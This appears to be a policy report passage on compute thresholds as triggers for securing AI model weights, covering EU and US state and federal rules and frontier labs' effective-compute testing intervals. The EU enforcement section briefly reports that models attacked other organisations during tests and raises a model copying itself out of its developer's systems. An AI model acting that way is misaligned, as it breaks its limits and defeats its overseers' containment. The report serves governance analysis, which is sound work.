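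Heim and Koessler call training compute a very crude proxy for risk. More compute usually lowers a model's prediction error, a lower error usually makes it more capable, and greater capability usually makes it riskier, but each of these relationships is loose. Heim and Koessler would therefore filter models by compute first, then use capability tests to decide on the final safeguards. Precautions could start at the compute threshold, as long as the developer may drop them later if they prove unnecessary. Pistillo and colleagues likewise call the threshold a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny, but Lennart Heim co-wrote both papers, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

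Both papers also say that outsiders can verify compute. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, without seeing the customer's data or model design. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre that Heim also co-wrote, suggests comparing the results of the two formulas. A developer that understated its training tokens would then have to falsify its chip records to match.

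No one routinely verifies training compute independently. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU and the United States had relied on figures reported by developers, and that neither had set up an independent technical check. Cloud billing records are available now, but they don't cover a developer's own data centres or add up a run spread across several providers. Software can distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy when customers cooperate, but no one has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. Chips that securely count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, according to an estimate Ansari cites, and four more years to become widespread.

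Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that large-scale cheating is unlikely because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. That seems right for a training run kept entirely secret. The argument is less reassuring about a company that reports 9.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP when a different but defensible count would give 1.06 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

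### Hooker's objections

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the compute thresholds governments have adopted are likely to fail. She writes that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, because better data and training methods let developers get better performance from less compute. In one of her examples, Aya 23, a model with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

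This evidence is about size, which is only one of the two factors in the formula. The European Commission lists a 600-million-parameter model that trained on 36 trillion tokens, using 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Another model on the list has more than six times as many parameters but trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, using 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. A small model that beats a large one may therefore have used just as much compute. Hooker's broader point about data and methods doesn't depend on these comparisons and has held up well.

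She also objects that no government has justified the number it chose, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Heim and Koessler accept that the right level is highly uncertain, but say that her essay lacks nuance about what thresholds are for. A filter only requires that models below the line are very unlikely to be able to help with a biological weapon, which is a much weaker claim than predicting that a model at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP will be able to. The weaker claim still needs evidence, and a security trigger depends on it more than a reporting rule does because a stolen model can't be recovered.

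Hooker criticises the thresholds as precautionary, noting that no deployed model met the American one when she wrote. Being precautionary is an advantage for weight security, since the trigger has to take effect before the dangerous model exists. Her complaint that governments hadn't properly defined how to count FLOP was justified in 2024. The Commission's guidelines have since resolved much of this for the EU, but the gaps around distillation and published synthetic data remain.

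She instead proposes a threshold that moves with each year's models and an index that combines several performance measures. *The Limits of Thresholds*, from Cohere, the model developer where she led a research lab, proposes similar ideas. A moving threshold would address her concern that a fixed one will cover more and more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 81 models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by the end of 2028. The index would rely on test results, which come too late to decide how to protect checkpoints. Transformer adds that without some cheap filter, every new model would need expensive tests for dangerous capabilities, which many startups couldn't afford.

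### Compute and capability in recent models

Compute predicts performance fairly well when the training method stays the same. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* estimates how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute, using eight Llama 3 models that Meta released over eight months in 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4, did at least as well as this relationship predicted.

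Each GPT model before GPT-5 used more training compute than the last. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less than GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks, including coding. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5's pre-training would have taken about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP if it had continued the pattern.

Epoch attributes the reversal to reasoning training, which let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. To illustrate, it supposes that GPT-4.5 took about $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of further training, and that the new methods would have achieved the same result with $20 million and $2 million. Epoch warns that the tenfold figure is rough and varies by benchmark. It also thinks OpenAI chose the smaller model partly because applying the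 new methods to a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken too long, given pressure from competitors.

A trigger set between the training compute of GPT-4.5 and that of GPT-5 would have given GPT-4.5 strong protection and GPT-5 less, even though GPT-5 was probably more worth stealing. A lower threshold would cover both, but also more models that don't need the protection. Raising the threshold to follow the largest runs would have made the problem worse, because by Epoch AI's count, most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, while the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. Some very large models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly outperform their best competitors.

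Strong models have also come from much smaller runs. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 has 37 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP before its later training. That is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of 10<sup>26</sup>. DeepSeek published the weights, so they don't need protection from theft, but a developer using similar methods in private could produce a comparable model while staying well below both thresholds.

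Erben and colleagues accept that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, but still consider compute the best measurement available before deployment. They suggest using it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of ability. For weight security, the evidence supports protecting a model early if its compute total is high, but a low total is much weaker evidence that ordinary security is enough.

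### Compute spent on answers

Developers can also improve a model's results by letting it work longer on each question during inference, when the finished model is run. A reasoning model may write out many steps or try several approaches before it answers, and none of this adds to its training compute.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can make up for a roughly 100-fold reduction in training compute. On mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times as much can make up for a 1,000- to 10,000-fold reduction. If the lower estimate applied to a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, that model could match one trained with 10<sup>26</sup>. However, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that a model of GPT-4's generation might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times more inference compute, because performance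 levels off until researchers find ways to go further.

As of September 2026, none of the thresholds reviewed in *Beyond Training* (2026) attached any obligation to inference, and the paper still recommends training compute as a first screen. Adding inference to the total would be difficult because the total would then depend on how people use the model as well as on the model itself. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests a second, lower threshold for training compute as one possible fix.

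Inference is a particular problem for weight security because the thief decides how much to spend on it. A developer may limit its customers to short answers, but whoever steals the weights can run them for as long as they can pay. At RAND's 2024 price of under $0.005 per thousand tokens, a thousand-token answer would cost under $5 even with a thousand times the inference compute. Even a criminal group could afford that for a few important questions. The developer therefore has to judge the weights by what they could do with a generous inference budget, which training compute does not measure.

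### What outsiders know about the 2026 models

Nobody outside the companies can properly repeat these comparisons for the leading closed models of 2026, because the developers have not published the parameter counts and training tokens for the first formula or the chip-hours for the second. Erben and colleagues had the same difficulty in 2025. Of the reasoning-model developers they named, only DeepSeek had given details of its training methods and compute. Companies whose models cross the EU threshold must notify the European Commission, but the Commission has promised to protect confidential data, so the figures may never become public.

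In September 2025, Epoch AI expected training compute to start growing again and thought GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5. If so, the newest models may again rank in roughly the same order by compute as by capability, but OpenAI hasn't released the figures needed to check this. Each developer has the figures for its own models, so it could compare the compute used to train past models with the results of its later tests. It could then set its threshold below the smallest training run that produced a model that needed stronger protection.

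## Laws that tie weight security to a compute threshold

A developer can base a compute threshold on its own past models, but lawmakers must choose one number for every company. Since 2023 they have chosen 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in the European Union and 10<sup>26</sup> in the United States. The threshold determines which developers a rule covers, and the rules differ widely in what those developers must do about their weights. EU law requires them to secure the weights. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a description of how they secure their weights and then follow it. A US federal order that lapsed in 2025 required developers only to report to the government.

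| Rule and status | Threshold | Who it covers | When the duty starts | What it requires for weights | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act; enforceable for these models since August 2026 | More than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market | Notice within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold; security from training onwards | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | European Commission, through its AI Office |
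| EU Code of Practice; voluntary | Same as the Act | Signatories | During training | Choose which attackers to stop, including non-state groups and insiders, and protect the model against them | European Commission, when it checks compliance with the Act |
| California SB 53; in force since January 2026 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | At the start of a run meant to cross the threshold, though early checkpoints are a grey area | Publish and follow a description of how the company secures unreleased weights | State Attorney General |
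| New York RAISE Act; from January 2027 | Same as California | Same revenue test, for models with a link to New York | Same as California | Same as California, but "in detail" | State Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315; from January 2027, with the main duties from January 2028 | Same as California | Same revenue test | At the start of training, with the same grey area | Same as California, plus a yearly independent audit | State Attorney General |
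| Executive Order 14110; October 2023 to January 2025 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Companies developing such a model or intending to | Before training | Report the measures that protect the weights | US Commerce Department |
| California SB 1047; vetoed September 2024 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in computing | Developers of such models | Before training | Put reasonable protections in place | State Attorney General |
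| AI Diffusion Rule; January to May 2025 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more | Anyone exporting the weights of a closed model | When the weights leave the country | Obtain a licence, unless an exception applies | US Commerce Department |

### The EU's duty to secure weights

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those that rival the most advanced models in capability and could cause large-scale harm. Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A developer can try to show that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its benchmark results or number of users.

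Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission confirms in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that the duty applies to models still in development. Suppose a company approves a plan on 1 January for the run of 9.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP from the previous section, with training to start in March. It knows that the model will exceed 10<sup>25</sup>, so it must notify by 15 January. If another company plans to stop at 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> but decides during reinforcement learning to continue past the threshold, it has two weeks from that decision to notify.

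This is the kind of early information that a security trigger needs, but the company can start training without waiting for a reply to the notice. The notification rule also sets no date by which particular security controls must be ready.

Article 55 requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Because the threshold is low, this duty covers most of a large run. If the example run takes 75 days at a steady pace, it passes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP after about eight days, before its checkpoints are worth much. It would not pass 10<sup>26</sup> until two-fifths of the way through reinforcement learning, when a thief could already take a nearly finished model.

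The word "adequate" gives a security team little guidance. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) adds some detail. Independent experts drafted it, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories commit to protecting a model throughout its life cycle, until they publish its weights or securely delete them, so an abandoned training run needs protection for as long as its checkpoints remain on the company's servers. The Code exempts some models that are less capable than freely downloadable ones.

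Each signatory sets a Security Goal, which names the attackers that its controls are meant to stop. The goal must cover non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. It must also take account of what the company's models can do now and are likely to do later. The minimum categories resemble the attackers in RAND's SL3, which are criminal syndicates and insiders. A company that expects foreign intelligence services to target it must include them, but the Code leaves that assessment to the company. The Code is stricter on insiders than Anthropic's 2025 ASL-3 standard, which excluded people with persistent access to the systems that process weights.

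ALLAI, a Dutch AI policy organisation, summarises the controls in its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). They include keeping intruders out of the network, fixing exploitable flaws, protecting unreleased weights and guarding against insiders. Signatories may introduce them in stages as a model becomes more capable. This makes sense when a run's first checkpoints are nearly worthless, but developers again have to judge how capable a half-trained model is.

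The Act also has a gap for models that a company never sells. Its duties apply to companies that place a model on the EU market, so a developer that trains a model in the United States and uses it there only for its own research may have no duty under the Act to secure it. Thiergart and colleagues expect in-house research to account for a growing share of a model's value. If it does, EU law could fail to cover the most valuable weights.

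### EU enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself, require a developer to reduce risks, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also restrict a model's sale, or withdraw or recall the model. The Commission says it prefers to start with informal compliance talks, which had been under way for a year by then, and to use its formal powers only when talks aren't enough.

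The Commission used those powers before the end of the month. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the safety requests covered how companies protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks, use outside evaluators, and monitor models after release. A second group of requests, to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and summaries of training data.

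The description of the safety requests is broad enough to include theft of weights by outsiders or staff, and a model copying itself out of the company's systems. The requests are legally binding under Article 91, and a company that sends false or incomplete answers risks a fine. If the answers don't settle whether a company complies, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. A model evaluation would provide little evidence of whether someone could steal the weights, since that depends on the company's buildings, staff and networks.

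About six weeks after the requests went out, Virkkunen said that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, as the Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) reported on 9 October. Both American companies had acknowledged that their models attacked other organisations during tests. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said in September that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

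The incidents behind this pressure involved models breaking into other companies' systems, so regulators can learn more from these incidents about containing a model than about preventing its theft. The remedies are also better suited to containment, since a recall would not affect a stolen copy. For weight security, the information requests are more useful than the recall power because they can reveal weak protection before a theft.

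### State laws that require a description

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including those used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to an earlier model. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The law's text appears in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

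SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers ten topics, including how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders, and which capability thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk. The law therefore relies on two kinds of trigger. The state sets a compute threshold for who needs a framework, and each company sets the capability thresholds that determine what happens to each model.

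SB 53 sets no minimum standard for protecting weights, but it requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. A company would break the law if it promised to keep weights on isolated servers and then copied them to laptops, but it can reduce its obligations by promising less. Employees can report violations, and false statements about compliance are illegal unless the company made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The company can also redact details from what it publishes to protect its cybersecurity. Publishing its defences in full would be unwise, but redaction makes it harder for outsiders to tell a strong programme from a weak one.

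Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, preferred the original version of New York's RAISE Act to California's SB 53 because the New York version required reasonable cybersecurity protections (*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard*, 2025). Under that version, a developer's published protocol had to include reasonable administrative, technical and physical protections, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The law firm adds that the original version covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model if the developer spent at least $5 million on the distillation. It would therefore have applied to some student models well below the compute threshold.

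New York has since replaced that version. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the changes on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, has the same compute threshold, revenue test and clause on unreleased weights as California's law. It no longer describes the protections as "reasonable" and no longer includes the distillation clause. New York requires slightly more than California in one respect, because a company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" weight security, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" it.

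Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, copies the clause on weights and adds a yearly audit. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, must have access to unredacted documents, and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied. Since compliance includes following the framework, an auditor could check whether the promised controls on weights exist. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York requires a similar audit. The audits begin in 2028 and will make a company's description more trustworthy, but an auditor must still report that a company complied if it kept a weak promise.

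### When the state duties begin

California's definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has started training a frontier model and intends to use more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A company planning a run of 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations is therefore covered from the first day of training. It is less clear whether the law covers the run's early checkpoints. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a model weight as a number in a frontier model. Read literally, these definitions exclude the weights in a checkpoint saved at 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

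A court could reject that reading, because the law also refers to someone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which implies that an unfinished model can count. New York uses the same definitions. Illinois drops the phrase about intending to use the compute, which makes its starting point slightly vaguer. Companies can avoid the problem by writing frameworks that cover every checkpoint of a planned frontier run, but none of the three laws clearly requires this.

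The revenue test creates a larger gap. A startup with billions of dollars from investors and no products could train a model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP without having to publish anything about how it secures the weights, because it had little revenue in the previous year. The test spares small companies the paperwork, but revenue has little to do with how dangerous a stolen model would be. A new laboratory may also have less mature security than established ones.

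In other respects the state laws reach further than EU law. They cover models that a company uses only internally, if the company and the model meet the tests. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in internal use. New York and Illinois require a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts, but does not cover how well the company protects its weights.

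If someone steals the weights, the state may not find out. All three laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents", within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and only studied it, the developer would not have to report the theft under these laws. The EU Code covers this case better because it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, whether or not anyone is hurt.

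The maximum penalties also differ greatly. For a company with $10 billion in annual turnover, a fine of 3% under EU law would be $300 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. A $1 million fine would probably cost such a company less than reaching SL3. Any pressure from the state laws is more likely to come from publicity, whistleblowers and, in Illinois, auditors than from fines.

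### Rules that lapsed or failed

California came close to enacting a real security trigger in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required developers to put reasonable administrative, technical and physical protections in place before training a covered model. The protections had to be appropriate to the model's risks, including the risk from "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's term for skilled and patient attackers who often work for states. The bill covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a computing cost above $100 million, which the developer would have estimated using market prices at the start of training.

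SB 1047 best addresses the timing problem of the rules in the table, because it made the protections due by the start of the training run. A company with weak security would have had to delay training, which would have given it a reason to start building the protections early. "Reasonable" was a vague standard, but a court or regulator could have compared a company's controls with those of its competitors and with published standards.

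Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a rule for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Some strong reasoning models have since needed little compute, which supports his point about which models to cover. His objection is less persuasive as a reason to leave the largest models without a security requirement, because the bill would still have protected some dangerous models even if it missed others. When California's legislature returned to the subject in SB 53, it kept the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold and dropped the duty to put protections in place before training.

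President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about planned and current training above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They had to report who owned and held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and how they guarded the training process against sophisticated attackers. The order set a lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, since these can be dangerous at a smaller scale.

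This was only a duty to report, so a company that truthfully reported weak security would have complied. The reports could still have been useful, because officials would have learned about a large run early enough to offer help or warn of a threat. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

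The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department issued a week before that, required a licence to export a closed model's weights if its training had used at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. The rule did not cover open-weight models. An export control restricts where the owner may send the weights, so it can keep a company from placing them in a badly protected foreign data centre, but it does little to prevent theft within the United States. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the department announced that it would rescind it.

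### Changing a threshold

A fixed compute threshold that suits this year's models will suit later ones less well, as more of them exceed it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

The EU can adjust its threshold most easily. The Act lets the Commission change it in response to better algorithms or more efficient hardware, and add benchmarks as further criteria. The Commission does this through a delegated act, secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. Raising the threshold would remove the legal security duty from some models, so for weight protection the Commission would need evidence that those models are safe to leave under ordinary security.

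In California, the Department of Technology has to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027. It considers, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Those criteria favour compute over capability tests. The department can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticise the law for being hard to update. The legislature acknowledged in the act that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that it might then need to legislate again.

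New York's new office can write rules to implement the RAISE Act and may ask developers for more information, such as copies of their frameworks. It's unclear whether the office can change the 10<sup>26</sup> figure, which is part of the statute. From 2028 the office will publish a yearly report with suggested amendments, and the Illinois emergency management agency will do the same from 2029. Even after a theft or a near miss, either state's legislature could take a year or more to act.

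SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the bill's compute threshold starting in 2027. An agency can update a threshold faster than a legislature can, but it has to resist pressure from the companies it regulates at each review.

### Executive Order 14409 and Congress

Current US federal policy relies on a capability test and doesn't use compute at all. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, instructs officials to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models perform well enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules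 out any mandatory licence.

The order sets a general policy of protecting American intellectual property from theft, and it provides for cybersecurity and insider-risk safeguards when developers give the government access to their models. It doesn't contain the term "model weights", and neither provision requires developers to secure weights on their own computers. A memorandum that the president issued three days later is more relevant. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI technology, which could include joint testing and technical support.

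A cyber test measures danger more directly than training compute does. It could identify a small model that is very good at breaking into computers, and it would exclude a huge one that isn't. But officials need a working model to test, so the result comes after valuable checkpoints exist. The test also covers only one kind of danger, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would presumably not be covered.

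Developers can't plan for a threshold they don't know. Semafor reported that the White House had discussed its evaluation framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but didn't intend to publish the details. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) argues that a developer should be able to predict before a training run ends whether its model will face review. It suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a compute or capability screen, much as export controls have long used public limits on encryption and computer hardware. Semafor's columnist, by contrast, thinks there is little to publish yet and that the government has good reason to keep knowledge of offensive cyber capabilities private.

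If the passing score is secret, a developer can't easily train a model to fall just below it. For weight security, though, a secret threshold does more harm than good, because a company needs six to 12 months' notice to reach SL3 and would get none. De Mooy's public screen would give companies that notice if the government set it low enough and they could apply it to a training plan.

Congress is considering bills that would bring back a public compute threshold. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which the Congressional Research Service listed as a discussion draft in July 2026, uses a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to De Mooy. She says it combines transparency mandates, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, introduced in 2025, would require evaluations of certain models before deployment,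 and the AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell Congress about serious incidents. As De Mooy and the Congressional Research Service describe them, none of these bills includes SB 1047's proposed requirement that developers secure their weights before training.

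## Effective compute: adjusting for better algorithms

A trigger that counts raw compute would very likely have ranked GPT-5 below GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many tasks. Effective compute is meant to fix this by measuring how much compute an older, fixed training method would have needed to reach the same performance. If a new method is four times as efficient as the old one, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP counts as 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind used effective compute in their first safety frameworks to decide when to test a model. Anthropic's tests also determined when training had to pause until security improved.

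### Deriving it from a scaling law

A language model's loss is a measure of how badly it predicts the next token in text that it hasn't trained on. With a fixed training method, loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows. Researchers call a formula for such a curve a scaling law, and a simple one is

*L* = *E* + *k* × *C*<sup>−γ</sup>,

where *L* is the loss and *C* is the training compute. *E* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The developer finds *E*, *k* and γ by training several models of different sizes with the old method and fitting the curve to their losses.

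It then trains a model with the new method and measures the loss, *L*<sub>new</sub>. Solving the formula for compute gives the amount the old method would have needed:

*C*<sub>eff</sub> = (*k* / (*L*<sub>new</sub> − *E*))<sup>1/γ</sup>.

Dividing *C*<sub>eff</sub> by the compute that the new run actually used gives the efficiency gain.

Suppose that *E* is 1.80, γ is 0.1, and the old method reached a loss of 2.30 with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The new method reaches 2.15 with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The part of the loss above *E* has fallen from 0.50 to 0.35, so

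*C*<sub>eff</sub> = 10<sup>24</sup> × (0.50 / 0.35)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP,

and the efficiency gain is about 3.5.

The tenth power makes the result very sensitive to small errors. If the measured loss were 2.14 instead of 2.15, a difference of less than half a percent, effective compute would be 4.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>, a third higher. The curve itself is also uncertain. Few developers would pay for a huge run with an outdated method, so they have to extrapolate from smaller runs, and the result depends heavily on γ. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured exponent of 0.093 for the Transformer, the standard design for language models, and cites other studies with values up to 0.154. The studies used different data and different ways of splitting text into tokens. If the exponent in the example were 0.154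 instead of 0.1, effective compute would be about 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and the new method would appear to offer no gain.

In 2023, Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have needed without any improvements to pre-training or fine-tuning techniques. It planned to track this through measures of capability, such as loss on a test set. The definition doesn't specify which earlier techniques serve as the baseline or which test set to use.

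### Anthropic's 4x interval and 6x buffer

Anthropic's first policy required a test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including during training. The company aimed for a sixfold safety buffer between the effective compute at which a test would give a warning and the level it considered dangerous.

The buffer had to be larger than the interval because a model can cross the warning level just after a test. Suppose the warning level is an effective compute of *T*, so the feared level is 6*T*. In the worst case, the developer tests a model just below *T* and finds nothing. The next test, at almost 4*T*, gives the warning, and effective compute can then grow by another 6/4 = 1.5x before it reaches the feared level. Anthropic intended this margin to let training continue safely during the tests.

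If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, growing by 1.5x takes

12 × ln 1.5 / ln *g* months.

Anthropic's current policy gives an example in which compute grows threefold and algorithms improve threefold each year, which makes *g* equal to 9 and the margin about 2.2 months. Compute for the largest training runs has grown faster, about fivefold a year according to Epoch AI. If algorithms also improved sixfold a year, *g* would be 30 and the margin about 1.4 months. If the test happened to come exactly at *T*, the whole 6x would remain, which would last nearly ten months at 9x a year.

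At either rate, the margin was long enough for the month that Anthropic later allowed for a full assessment, but much too short for the six to 12 months needed to build SL3. For the test to give that much notice even in the worst case, the buffer would have to equal the interval multiplied by the growth during construction:

| Growth in effective compute per year | Time for 1.5x growth | Buffer needed for six months' notice | Buffer needed for 12 months' notice |
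|---|---|---|---|
| 9x | 2.2 months | 12x | 36x |
| 30x | 1.4 months | 22x | 120x |
| 300x | 0.9 months | 69x | 1,200x |

The last row combines fivefold growth in compute with a 60-fold yearly improvement in algorithms, the top of the published range discussed below. Even the 36x buffer would be hard to use. Pre-training compute grew only tenfold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, so the test would have to detect a danger more than one generation in advance. Anthropic's policy relied on pausing the run instead.

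Yearly averages also don't show how quickly compute accumulates in a single run. The new method's efficiency gain applies from the first day, so effective compute rises in proportion to raw compute throughout the run. In a 100-day run at constant speed, the model has received a quarter of its compute by day 25. A developer could test that day, find nothing, and not reach the next 4x mark until the run ended 75 days later.

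A warning early in the run leaves little time. If it comes on day *d*, another 1.5x takes only *d*/2 more days. A warning on day 20 leaves ten days and one on day 60 leaves 30, so there is time for a month of testing only if the warning comes after about day 60. If it comes earlier, the developer would have to pause or slow training while it investigated.

Anthropic also required tests every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. If effective compute grows 9x a year on average, it grows only about 1.7x in three months, so between large runs the three-month deadline would usually trigger a test before the compute rule did.

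### Intervals at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) appeared three months after Anthropic's policy. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's plan to evaluate its frontier models at every doubling of effective compute during training runs. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the same interval and adds that OpenAI would fine-tune the model for dangerous capabilities, then test it with and without its safeguards.

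Google DeepMind chose a longer interval in 2024. According to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critique on the same forum, the company planned to run evaluations after every 6x increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, with a safety buffer of at least 6x. Google DeepMind described these intervals as an aim, so it could miss one without breaking a commitment.

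The difference between the intervals is bigger than it looks. If all three companies had a buffer of exactly 6x, they would have had the following margins in the worst case:

| Company and interval | Last interval of a 100-day run | Growth left after a late warning | Time left at 9x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2x | Final 50 days | 3x | 6 months |
| Anthropic, 4x | Final 75 days | 1.5x | 2.2 months |
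| Google DeepMind, 6x | Final 83 days | None | None |

Google DeepMind's testing interval was as long as its buffer, so its first warning could have come just as a model reached the feared level. It would have needed a 9x buffer to match Anthropic's margin. OpenAI's interval gives the most notice but requires the most testing. If each round takes a month, a 100-day run with tests on days 25, 50 and 100 would be under evaluation for much of its length.

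### Why Anthropic dropped the buffer

To set a buffer, a developer needs to know how dangerous abilities grow with compute, which a plot of loss against compute doesn't show. If a model's score on a biology test triggers a warning, the developer has to show that a model with six times the effective compute still couldn't give serious help with a weapon. That requires predicting how the score rises with compute and what a given score means outside the test.

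Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one unnamed domain to establish the 6x buffer. It couldn't confidently predict a buffer with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. The company considered the risk minimal while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

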